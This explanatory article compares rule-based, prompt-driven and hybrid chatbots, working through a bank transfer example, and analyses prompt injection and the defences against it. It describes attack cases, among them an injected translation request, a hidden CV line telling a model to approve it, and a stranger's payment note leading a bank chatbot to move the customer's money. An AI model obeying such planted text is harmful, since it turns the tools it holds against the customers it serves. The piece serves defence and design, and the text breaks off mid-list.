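# Prompt-driven and rule-based chatbots: flexibility, controllability and prompt injection

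## How rule-based and prompt-driven chatbots produce a reply

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Banks, airlines, shops and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions and carry out small tasks, such as booking a seat or blocking a lost card.

In a rule-based chatbot, people write the possible replies and actions in advance, and fixed logic chooses among them. In a prompt-driven chatbot, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) writes the replies and chooses the actions, guided by written instructions. Hybrid chatbots combine the two. Rule-based chatbots are usually considered predictable but rigid, and prompt-driven ones able to handle open conversation but harder to control. This is roughly right, though "control" covers several different things. The differences show up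 even in a very small task, such as helping a bank customer send money to somebody.

### ELIZA and pattern matching

The best-known early chatbot is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program scans a sentence from left to right for keywords, and a higher-ranked keyword displaces a lower-ranked one (Weizenbaum, *ELIZA*, 1966). Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template has recipes for putting the parts back together. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for "you", then any number of words, then "me". The recipe drops the opening, keeps "hate" and produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program would treat any other verb the same way, because it doesn't use the verb's meaning. When a sentence contains no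 keyword, the program prints a content-free remark or reuses something from earlier in the conversation.

ELIZA's keywords and rules are in a script separate from the program, so people can change the conversation without changing the code. The output is also highly repeatable. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) got the original code running again and tested it with the 1966 script, after correcting some typing errors. The program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

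Nothing in ELIZA's design represents a task, though. It could turn "I want to send money to John" into a question about wanting, but it would never make the transfer.

### The industrial pipeline: intent, slots, flow, template

Task-based chatbots added the frame, a set of named blanks (slots) to fill in, such as the departure city and the date. GUS, a travel-planning system, introduced it in 1977. According to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), this became the dominant industrial design for more than 30 years and reached phones around 2010 in assistants such as Apple's Siri.

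Suppose the customer types "I want to send $55 to John". The pipeline starts by assigning the message to an intent, one of a fixed list of purposes such as "transfer money", "check balance" or "block card". The simplest systems use hand-written patterns. An alarm clock might look for "wake me", "set the alarm" or "get me up". Most systems instead use a trained classifier, a statistical model that learns to label new sentences from examples that people have labeled with the right intent.

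The next step is slot filling, in which a model marks each word as the start of a slot value, the continuation of one, or neither. In "fly to San Francisco", "San" starts the destination and "Francisco" continues it. Other code then converts the value to a standard form, such as the airport code SFO. In the transfer message, the useful values are "John" and "55". The model often labels these only as a person and a number, so the code that manages the conversation has to identify the person as the recipient and the number as the amount.

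That code then follows a flow, the written sequence of steps and branches that completes one task. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, give a minimal flow for a transfer:

1. Collect the recipient.
2. Collect the amount.
3. Initiate the transfer.

Each "collect" step has a template, which is a question written in advance. The templates here are "Who are you sending money to?" and "How much do you want to send?" The code sends a question only if the customer hasn't already given the answer. A customer who opens with "I want to send money" gets both questions, while the one who wrote "$55 to John" gets neither.

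A real bank would want more than three steps, and Bocklisch and colleagues also give a fuller version. After collecting the amount, the code checks the customer's funds. If they fall short, it displays a message, empties the amount slot and asks for the amount again. Otherwise it asks for confirmation. A "no" ends the flow, and only a "yes" leads to the transfer, after which one template reports success and another reports failure. Developers write all of these branches in advance, so the bank's lawyers could read every sentence the chatbot can produce, with blanks for names and amounts.

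The weak point is the first step, interpreting the message. Builders of speech systems manage this with confidence scores. In a scheme that Jurafsky and Martin describe, the system rejects the message when confidence is low ("I'm sorry, I didn't understand that"), asks "Is that correct?" when confidence is somewhat higher, and confirms within its next question when confidence is higher still, as in "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" At very high confidence, it skips confirmation. Asking outright makes errors easy to fix, but doing so every time is slow and awkward.

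### The same task as a prompt

In a prompt-driven chatbot, the builder writes a system prompt: instructions that come before the conversation in the text the model reads. For the transfer it might run like this:

> You are the assistant of a retail bank. Help customers send money. Find out who the money is for and how much to send. Check that the customer has enough funds. Repeat the details and ask the customer to confirm them before you call the transfer tool. Answer questions about fees only from the bank's fees page. If you cannot help, offer to connect the customer with a member of staff.

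The model also receives descriptions of a few tools, which are pieces of software that its output can trigger. One checks a balance, one initiates a transfer, and one blocks a card.

In *ADL*, Zeng and Yan (2025) used this prompt-driven style to rewrite some example banking tasks from Rasa, the chatbot software company where Bocklisch and colleagues work. For removing a payee, Rasa's format needs a flow, a slot, several templates and a named action. The prompt version needs one sentence of instructions and the name of the function that removes the payee. Their prompt for blocking a card is much longer, with five numbered steps, separate branches for damaged, stolen and travellers' cards, and an instruction to jump back to an earlier step if the address is wrong. It reads rather like a flow written out in English. The bank still has to work out its business policy, the rules on what the chatbot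 may do and in what order, but a different mechanism carries it out.

That mechanism is prediction. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, a language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. In their example, after "So long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To produce a reply, the software goes through a loop:

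1. It puts the system prompt in front of the conversation so far, where the customer does not see it.
2. It cuts this text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers.
3. It runs those numbers through the model's neural network, which outputs a probability for every possible next token.
4. It picks one token. This may be the most probable one or a slightly less probable one, depending on a setting called temperature.
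5. It adds that token to the text and runs the network again, until the model generates a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The picking in step 4 is one reason why the same question can get differently worded answers.

Early language models often continued a prompt without following the instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model responded with a similar request about gravity. Developers fixed this with instruction tuning, a further round of training on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, which makes an answer the likely continuation of a request.

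Calvin University's *Introduction to Generative Modeling* states that "a conversation is a document." By the customer's third message, that document holds the bank's instructions, the tool descriptions, both sides of the conversation and the results of any earlier tool calls. It may also hold retrieved documents. For example, if the customer asks about fees, the software can search the bank's website and paste in the relevant page, so that the model continues from text that includes the actual fees. Special markers show where each part came from. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how the company trains its models to rank these sources when they conflict, with system messages first, then developers, then users, then the output of tools.

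### Tool calls

To transfer money, the chatbot needs a tool call, which is a request from the model for software to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". In this example, the model would generate a structured request containing the name of the transfer tool, the recipient John and the amount 55. The bank's code reads the request, runs the transfer and adds the result to the text. The model then continues, perhaps with a sentence to the customer or another tool call.

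The builder can partly control these requests. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict setting that makes each call match a declared form, so an amount is always a number, though not necessarily the one the customer meant. OpenAI also advises builders not to make the model fill in values the code already knows. If the code has the order number, for instance, the refund tool should have no field for it. A bank could likewise omit the field for the sender's account, which the login already identifies, so that the model cannot fill it in wrongly.

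### Three awkward messages

Both designs handle "I want to send $55 to John" without trouble. Customers are often less tidy than that.

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot, "I lost my wallet." The chatbot has intents for two tasks, blocking a card and replacing one, but the customer has described a situation that fits either. A basic classifier returns one label or a low confidence score. If the label is "block card", the chatbot starts the blocking flow, which is sensible but may leave the customer without a new card. If confidence is low, the chatbot apologizes and asks the customer to rephrase. A builder who anticipates this problem can solve it by adding a "lost wallet" intent with a flow that asks which cards are missing, but such additions make intent lists long.

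The prompt-driven chatbot writes a likely continuation of its instructions and the user's message, rather than matching the message against a list. If a bank's customer writes "I lost my wallet", a likely reply offers to block the cards and asks which ones. But Jurafsky and Martin warn that language models tend to avoid clarifying questions and so act on wrong assumptions about what the user wants. They cite 2024 work by Shaikh and colleagues, and newer models may well do better. The bank can also add a line to the prompt telling the model to ask first.

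Suppose a chatbot has asked a customer to confirm a transfer of $100 to John, and the customer answers that it should have been $110. A rule-based flow is waiting for a yes or a no at this point. Its classifiers usually label each message without using the earlier ones. Builders can feed them the conversation history, but Bocklisch and colleagues report that few do. So a developer has to write code that recognises the correction, replaces the value in the amount slot with 110, checks the funds again and repeats the question. This is not difficult for one slot in one flow, but it becomes tedious when customers can change any slot at any moment in any of fifty flows. Spoken corrections are harder to handle, because frustrated people talk louder and stretch their words, which makes speech recognition less accurate.

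For the prompt-driven chatbot, the correction is one more line in the document. The model will naturally continue by repeating the question with the new amount, even if the builder didn't plan for corrections. But both amounts are still in the text, and no slot records which one is current. The model generates the amount in the tool call, and although it will usually be 110, no step in the basic loop compares it with the figure the customer confirmed. If the bank wants that check, it has to add it to the code behind the tool.

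Bocklisch and colleagues use the example of a customer who wants to add a partner to a credit card, in a chatbot with no such task. The template reply is "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that," which is unhelpful but true and commits the bank to nothing. The chatbot gives this reply only if the classifier recognizes that the request is out of scope. Because the message mentions a card, the classifier could plausibly assign it to a card intent and start the wrong flow.

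The template never answers the question, but the prompt-driven chatbot can. If its input includes the right page, it may explain how to apply for a second card. Without that page, it may offer a member of staff, as instructed in the prompt, or it may describe a procedure that the bank does not have. Training reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, and an invented procedure can read as smoothly as a real one. The bank learns how good a reply is only after the chatbot has given it.

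### Why long lists of intents become hard to maintain

The obvious way to handle all three messages is to add more intents and branches. Large organisations do this, and industrial assistants often support hundreds of tasks. Bocklisch and colleagues argue that the approach works less well at that size. They have a commercial interest in this claim, since Rasa now sells a system without intents, but their reasons follow from the design and are easy to check.

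Part of the trouble is that the people who label example messages can't remember several hundred intents, so they label similar messages differently, and the classifier learns from the inconsistent labels. The number of possible confusions also grows faster than the number of intents. Thirty intents make 435 pairs that a classifier could mix up, and three hundred make 44,850. Most of those pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a mortgage enquiry and a forgotten password, but a bank with twenty intents about cards has many that are easy to confuse.

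Adding an intent can also break existing flows. When a builder adds "lost wallet" and retrains the classifier, some messages previously classified as "block card" are now assigned to the new intent. The code that manages the conversation depends on receiving particular intents in a particular order, so a flow that nobody changed can stop working. Builders therefore have to retest old flows after each addition, and even a small change takes more work as the chatbot grows.

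Prompt-driven chatbots avoid this problem but have a milder one. Tool descriptions take up room in the text the model reads, and the model is less accurate when it has too many tools to choose from. OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. Its newer models can search for more tools when they need them.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

People who call rule-based chatbots more controllable could mean any of three things, and the two designs compare differently on each.

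*Predictable wording* means that the builder knows beforehand what sentences the chatbot can produce. Templates provide this, but language models do not, partly because they pick tokens with some randomness and partly because each reply depends on all the earlier text. A slightly different opening message can change the wording ten turns later. This hardly matters for small talk, but it might matter a great deal for a sentence about interest rates.

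A chatbot has *predictable actions* if its builder knows what it can do and under what conditions. In the fuller transfer flow, the chatbot cannot reach the transfer step until the confirmation slot holds a yes, whereas the prompt-driven model will probably follow the instruction to "ask the customer to confirm". The bank still decides which tools exist, so a chatbot without a loan tool cannot grant a loan, but the model predicts when to call each available tool and what to put in the call.

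*Predictable understanding* means that the builder knows how the chatbot will interpret a new message. Hand-written patterns have this property, since anyone can check whether a message matches a pattern such as "set an alarm", but they fail on most of what people type. A trained classifier recognises far more phrasings, but nobody can tell in advance how it will classify a new one. A rule-based chatbot with a trained classifier, the standard industrial kind, therefore has predictable wording and actions but lacks predictable understanding.

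This gap matters because a flow will act on a misreading. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a system that fills the time slot with 11:30 when the user asks for an appointment at 10:30. The system can then follow every later step exactly as written and still book the wrong time. Similarly, a transfer flow could send $50 when the customer said $15, and the confirmation question is the only safeguard.

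A plain prompt-driven chatbot has none of the three in full, but it is much more likely to respond sensibly to messages that nobody planned for. Zeng and Yan, who favour prompts, concede that Rasa's approach gives finer control over the content and progress of a conversation. They leave open whether their own simplification produces a better chatbot, and note that there is no suitable benchmark to settle this.

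The builder also has to keep control of the chatbot when people deliberately try to make it misbehave. In direct prompt injection, a user sends a message that gets the model to depart from the builder's instructions. Indirect prompt injection does the same through instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or the note attached to a payment.

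## Why prompt injection works and what each design can rule out

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older security flaw. Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build each command by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the site then asks for a username and the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database runs the fragment, which might delete every user's record.

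In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had a similar weakness. Goodside asked the model to translate into French a sentence that contained an instruction, and the model followed the instruction instead of translating the sentence. The developer Simon Willison saw the connection with SQL, because builders were joining their own text to the user's to make prompts, much as careless programmers do to make database commands. Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

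### Why the database cure does not carry over

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the command with a placeholder where the username belongs. The database works out the structure of the command before putting the visitor's text into the placeholder, so the text can only be a name to search for, even if it looks like a command.

Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. OpenAI already offered a model with two such inputs, but it still followed instructions placed in the data. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

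*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the difficulty to the lack of a formal grammar in English. SQL has one, so a parser can tell which part of a query is the command and which part is a value. In English, "Block my card" may be a request or a quotation, and only the context shows which. A language model also has no separate places for commands and values, since it receives the bank's instructions, the customer's message and the note on a payment as one sequence of tokens.

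The markers around each part of the sequence help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that delimiters and role labels "do not create a hard security boundary". The model has learned in training to treat text after a user marker differently from text after a system marker, so a marker only makes some continuations more likely than others. The database, by contrast, is built so that it cannot run the contents of a placeholder.

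Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove this as a theorem. They require a model's decisions to refuse a request or call a tool to depend on what a message means, not on its encoding. A request should get the same decision in plain English, in another language or with meaningless characters added.

The proof starts with the problem of identifying where a token came from. The token "send" becomes the same list of numbers whether the bank or a customer wrote it. If both sources are equally common, any method of guessing the source from these numbers will be wrong at least ½(1 − TV) of the time, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources' distributions. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so the error can reach zero only if there is no overlap.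 In the samples that Pant and colleagues collected, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary.

This part is less conclusive than it looks. A model can also use each token's position and the markers, and for the deeper layers the overlap is an assumption, supported by some measurements on one small model. The argument about training is stronger. People can phrase the same request in an unlimited number of ways, and training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour on the training examples does not guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

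Pant and colleagues show that training alone cannot guarantee perfect prevention inside the model. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that such prevention is impossible, because a model might happen to behave well on every untested phrasing. In their small trial, two models refused all five attacks. The theorem also exempts any system in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead, and this exemption matters a good deal for chatbots.

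### The confusable deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against relying on the comparison with SQL at all. It instead compares the model to a "confused deputy". A deputy is a program with powers that the people sending it requests do not have, and it is confused when one of those people gets it to use its powers for their benefit.

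David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model obeys, it is a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. David C therefore sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

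Organisations should treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and distrust any product that claims to stop it. Filters that block known attack phrases are a poor defence because attackers can always rephrase. Builders should put most of their effort into fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not suit the task.

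*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, reports broad agreement among researchers that the problem is "not solvable, only containable". OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to be more optimistic, wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that even a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would not be safe. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no instruction to the model beyond an ordinary request, but the approval may be false, and the model has no way to check. If the model acts on such claims, an attacker can supply a false one, but if a builder makes it ignore them, it will also ignore genuine approvals. They call their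 argument informal, and it assumes that the model cannot look the approval up elsewhere; the dilemma mostly goes away when it can.

They also tested two of Meta's injection detectors on thousands of pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which claimed authority for a request in only one of the two emails. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They saw only the email, and the facts about what the user had authorised were elsewhere. Reading the email more carefully would not have supplied those facts, so the result supports the argument, but it is little evidence about the quality of the detectors.

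A filter also cannot always classify a plain instruction correctly without knowing what the user wanted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a completed report to a given address. That instruction is only text to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions.

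The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, and prompt injection has come first in every edition since 2023, including the latest, published in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried, so the ranking is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how much damage has occurred.

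Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third. In a statement that OWASP (2026) published with the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

### What hostile text can bring about

No model is guaranteed to resist prompt injection, so builders need to know what an attacker could do if an injection succeeds. David C suggests estimating this by supposing that the attacker could use the model's tools directly. This suggests comparing chatbot designs by listing every reply and action that any input could cause. For a rule-based chatbot, the list contains the replies and actions that developers wrote into the flows. For a prompt-driven chatbot, it contains every reply the model can write and every tool call that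 the back end (the organisation's own software behind the tools) accepts.

The bank's chatbot has three tools, for checking a balance, initiating a transfer and blocking a card. If the balance tool also returns recent payments, each with a note from the sender, hostile text can come from a logged-in customer typing in the chat or from a stranger who sends the customer a small payment with a note. Each tool acts on any account or card number it receives unless the back end checks who is logged in, in which case it accepts only that customer's own.

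| Design | What a hostile customer's messages can bring about | What a stranger's payment note can bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, no login check | The three tasks, on anybody's account | Nothing beyond its own display |
| Rule-based, login check | The three tasks, on the customer's own account | Nothing beyond its own display |
| Prompt-driven, no login check | Any reply, and any call to the three tools on anybody's account | Any reply to the customer, and any call to the three tools on anybody's account |
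| Prompt-driven, login check | Any reply, and any call to the three tools on the customer's own account | Any reply to the customer, and any call to the three tools on the customer's account |

In the rule-based chatbot, the code copies the note to the screen without interpreting it, so any instructions in the note have no effect. A hostile customer might confuse the classifier, but the classifier can only choose another intent from its list, and the transfer flow still requires confirmation.

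If the prompt-driven chatbot has no login check, only a line in the system prompt protects other customers' money, presumably one telling the model to deal only with the current customer's account. A single message that gets the model to ignore this line gives the sender access to every account in the bank. Adding the check prevents this, whatever the model does. Hostile customers can then move only their own money, which they could do anyway, but they can still get the model to write something foolish or offensive.

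But the login check does not stop the payment note. The right customer is logged in when the model reads the note, so the back end would accept a request to move that customer's money to the stranger. This is a classic confused deputy problem. The only obstacle is the line about confirmation in the system prompt, which no code enforces.

So the bank needs a second check that involves the customer. For example, fixed code could display the recipient and amount and make the transfer only after the customer presses a button. The note could then trigger only a request for approval, which is good enough as long as customers read what they approve. Hybrid chatbots extend this idea.

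The transfer flow makes one transfer for each confirmation, but a model can call a tool repeatedly. If the back end allows up to $500 per transfer and has no other limit, forty calls could move $20,000, so the bank would also need to limit the total.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this kind of analysis in terms of sources and sinks. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the payment note is the source and the transfer tool is the sink, and removing either one prevents the theft. But if the bank keeps notes out of the text the model reads, the chatbot can't tell a customer what a payment was for.

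Under a stricter rule, which David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. The model would then lose the transfer tool as soon as it read a stranger's note. According to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

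The comparison also shows that the NCSC's warning about unsuitable uses applies more to particular combinations of what a chatbot reads and what its tools can do than to banking as such. A chatbot that reads strangers' notes and can move unlimited sums without approval is a bad use of a language model. If the same chatbot's only tool blocks the customer's own card, the worst it can do with that tool is cause a nuisance, which many banks could reasonably accept.

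### Where the comparison can mislead

The short list for a rule-based chatbot is only as reliable as its code, which may allow more than the flows on paper suggest. The first row of the table already contains a serious fault, known as a missing access check. If a developer lets customers type in an account number without checking that it is theirs, this exposes every account in the bank, even though no language model is involved. A rule-based chatbot is also vulnerable to SQL injection if its code pastes the name in the recipient slot straight into a database command.

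These faults have done great damage. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s. But programmers know how to fix them, and once a fault is fixed, attackers can't bring it back by rewording their input. Prompt-driven chatbots also run on ordinary software, so they can have all of these faults in addition to prompt injection.

For many prompt-driven chatbots, unwanted replies are the only danger from prompt injection, so the comparison can also make these chatbots look worse than they are. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, point out that prompt injection becomes catastrophic when the application can access confidential data or take actions. A chatbot that answers questions about a museum's opening hours can do neither. A visitor could get it to recommend a rival museum or reveal its system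 prompt, which does no harm if the builder put no secrets there. Willison describes an early example, a recruitment company's Twitter bot that had nothing to steal. People got it to post absurd threats, which embarrassed the company.

A chatbot that can only reply with text can still do harm in some settings. If a stranger's text reaches the model, the reply may mislead a customer who trusts the bank, for example by giving them a false phone number. A wrong statement about a price or a refund might also bind the company. A rule-based chatbot avoids most of these problems, though its templates can be out of date.

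Finally, a list of possible actions shows only the worst case. It doesn't show how often an attack would succeed or how many honest customers each design would help. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean a better design, since a chatbot that can do nothing would have the shortest list.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

The main reply is that models can learn to resist prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2024 that models were vulnerable because they gave a stranger's text the same priority as the builder's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was an early form of the ranking that OpenAI now trains into its models, with builders above users and users above tools and web pages.

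A model trained to ignore every instruction from a lower rank would be useless, since a customer who asks for a reply in Spanish is also giving an instruction. So Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. They were stricter with text from web pages, and trained the model to ignore any instruction in it.

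The method made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant on every main test, and also to kinds of attack left out of the training examples. However, the trained model refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

OpenAI has since improved the training by using simple conflicts that a short program can grade, such as a user trying to get around a builder's rule to answer only yes or no. This avoids relying on another model as judge, which can make mistakes. The method raised the average score of a small model, GPT-5 Mini, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of whether it obeys the ranking (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026, *IH-Challenge*).

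That removes well over half of the failures, but an attacker can try more than once. As an illustration, if each independent attempt had a 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 46% over ten attempts and about 95% over fifty. Real attempts are not independent. Some models will resist a given attacker every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than these figures suggest. The bank can watch for repeated failures and block the account, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason.

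A measured attack success rate also applies only to the attacks tested. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine test collections by nine properties, such as whether the injected text is visible to the user and whether it takes effect only under some condition. They found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories appeared in none of the collections. A low success rate on one collection may therefore be a poor predictor of how a particular chatbot will handle the attacks it faces.

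Ranking text by its source also doesn't settle whether the text is true. The travel refund in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's example comes from a low-ranking source, but a useful assistant has to take some account of what the email says. An attacker can also always pretend to be a higher-ranking source, as Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in a passage quoted by Willison (2025): "Instruction hierarchy? Attackers claim priority." This is a little unfair to the method, because models are trained to disregard such claims. But recognizing a false claim is again a learned ability, and it can fail on a new one.

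A programmer can read the code for the bank's transfer flow and see that no message, including one nobody has thought of yet, leads to a transfer without confirmation. Testing a model can't provide that kind of assurance, however well the model scores.

Organisations do not usually demand this assurance of people, as OpenAI points out. Customers lie to human support staff and sometimes get refunds they should not have. Companies expect this, so they give staff rules and use software to limit how much anyone can refund. OpenAI recommends giving an AI model the same kind of limits. The analogy is good, although an attacker can easily try thousands of messages on a model, and a wording that works once may work in every conversation. A shop that limits refunds to $20 per customer could probably accept a model that fails on one in a thousand hostile messages, but a bank could not accept that rate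 from a chatbot that can empty an account in one action.

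## Hybrid designs that divide the work between rules and a language model

A hybrid chatbot uses a language model for work that hand-written rules do badly, mostly interpreting what people type, and fixed code for work where a mistake would have serious consequences. Builders divide the work in different ways. Some use the model only to translate the customer's words into commands. Others let it talk freely within one step of a procedure, act while a checker monitors it, or prepare an action that code carries out once the customer has agreed.

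In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that such designs should make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can meet this standard with current language models, so all their designs restrict what the assistant can do.

### The model translates and code does the rest

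The transfer flows that Bocklisch and colleagues wrote belong to CALM, the hybrid system without intents that Rasa sells. A language model reads the conversation so far, the flow descriptions and the slots that the current flow still needs, then generates a sequence of commands, usually one to three. The fixed list of possible commands covers starting or cancelling a flow, setting a slot, asking which of several flows the customer meant, answering from a knowledge base, making small talk and handing over to a person.

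For "I want to transfer $55 to John", the model generates:

```
StartFlow(transfer_money)
SetSlot(recipient, John)
SetSlot(amount, 55)
```

Code then takes over:

1. It checks that the commands are valid.
2. It puts the transfer flow on a stack, a pile of unfinished flows in which the code always works on the top one.
3. It fills the slots for the recipient and the amount.
4. It runs the flow. Both slots are full, so it skips those two questions, checks the customer's funds and asks the customer to confirm a transfer of $55 to John.

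Suppose the customer answers, "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" The model generates one command that sets the amount to 45 and another that starts the balance flow. The code replaces the amount, puts the balance flow on top of the stack and runs it, then returns to the transfer and asks the customer to confirm the new amount. The developer of the transfer flow wrote nothing to handle corrections or interruptions, because CALM comes with ready-made flows for them. Unlike a plain prompt-driven chatbot, CALM stores the current amount in a slot, which the transfer uses.

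The model can also use context that a classifier normally ignores. If the chatbot asks whether the customer is travelling in economy class and the customer replies "sadly", the model sets the slot to true. If the customer types only "card", the model generates a command listing the three card flows that might fit, and the code prompts the customer to choose one.

Bocklisch and colleagues claim that this design makes it impossible for a malicious user to override the business logic through prompt injection. They reason that the model's commands can add a flow to the stack or set a slot, but cannot directly edit or remove a flow that is already there. If "business logic" means the written steps, the claim is right, since the transfer step still requires a yes in the confirmation slot.

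But the claim is narrower than it seems, because the model still fills the slots and the flow acts on whatever they contain, including a wrong amount. If a slot holds an account number, the bank still needs the same login check.

The stranger's payment note is a harder case. Suppose one of the bank's flows displays recent payments with their notes. CALM gives the model the whole transcript so far, so the model would probably read the note at the next turn. If it followed the note, it could start a transfer and set the recipient to the stranger. The code would then run the flow up to the confirmation question, which would name the stranger, and the customer would presumably refuse.

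However, the confirmation is a slot too. In the fuller transfer flow, a setting makes the code ask for confirmation before it accepts an answer, so nothing can fill the slot in advance. But the customer's reply still goes through the model, and a misled model could translate "What's this?" into a yes. The attack would have to work twice in a row, which makes it less likely. The bank could easily prevent it by using a button that sends the customer's yes straight to the code.

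When CALM uses only templates, its wording is as predictable as that of any rule-based chatbot. Builders can also switch on a rephraser, a language model that rewrites each template to suit the conversation. For example, it can turn "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" into a sentence about adding users to a card. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the rewritten sentence may not keep the template's exact meaning. Hostile text in the conversation might also affect the wording, because the rephraser uses the conversation as input. The same problems apply to answers from the knowledge base if a model writes them. A cautious bank could leave the rephraser off for anything about fees or interest.

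Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a stricter version called the action-selector pattern. The model chooses from a list of predefined actions, and the results go to the customer without returning to the model. In their example, a customer-service chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings page for passwords or for payment details. A stranger's note has no effect because the model never reads it. A hostile customer can at most select an action from the list, so the list should contain only actions that are safe for any customer.

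Another case study is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. The chatbot searches documents the shop wrote, which are unlikely to contain hidden instructions as long as product reviews are left out. A login check stops customers from returning other people's purchases. Two main risks remain. A customer may paste in a hostile prompt from elsewhere that makes the chatbot leak the customer's own data through a link, or a user may get the chatbot to write something embarrassing and post a screenshot.

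One remedy is a classifier that rejects messages unrelated to furniture. It makes a single decision for each message, so an attacker can get an unrelated request past it by including a furniture question in the same message. A stricter remedy is a list of allowed requests. Software uses numerical representations of meaning to compare each message with the list, and carries out the matching request if the message is close enough. This also blocks honest customers' requests that nobody anticipated.

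In the remaining remedy, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation, the model first turns the customer's message into a database query, and the software then deletes the message before a model writes up the result. If somebody asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into a large discount, the trick never reaches the model that writes the quote. Harmless requests about the reply, such as a request to keep the explanation simple, are also lost unless the builder passes them on separately.

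### The model converses inside one step at a time

CALM's model does not normally talk to the customer. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe a design in which a language model talks to the customer but receives only a small part of the procedure at any time. They work at Observe.AI, which supplies chatbots to call centres, and hope to replace telephone menus, known as interactive voice response (IVR).

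Their "dynamic-prompt agent" starts from a graph of the procedure. A loan application, for example, has steps for checking identity, evaluating credit, assessing finances, assessing risk and making the decision. Each step has its own instructions, its own tools and conditions for moving on. The chatbot then works as follows:

1. The model receives the instructions and tools for the current step only.
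2. It talks to the customer until it has what it needs, and calls a tool.
3. Fixed code reads the tool's result and tests the conditions, such as whether the risk level is "acceptable".
4. The code selects the next step and replaces both the instructions and the tools.

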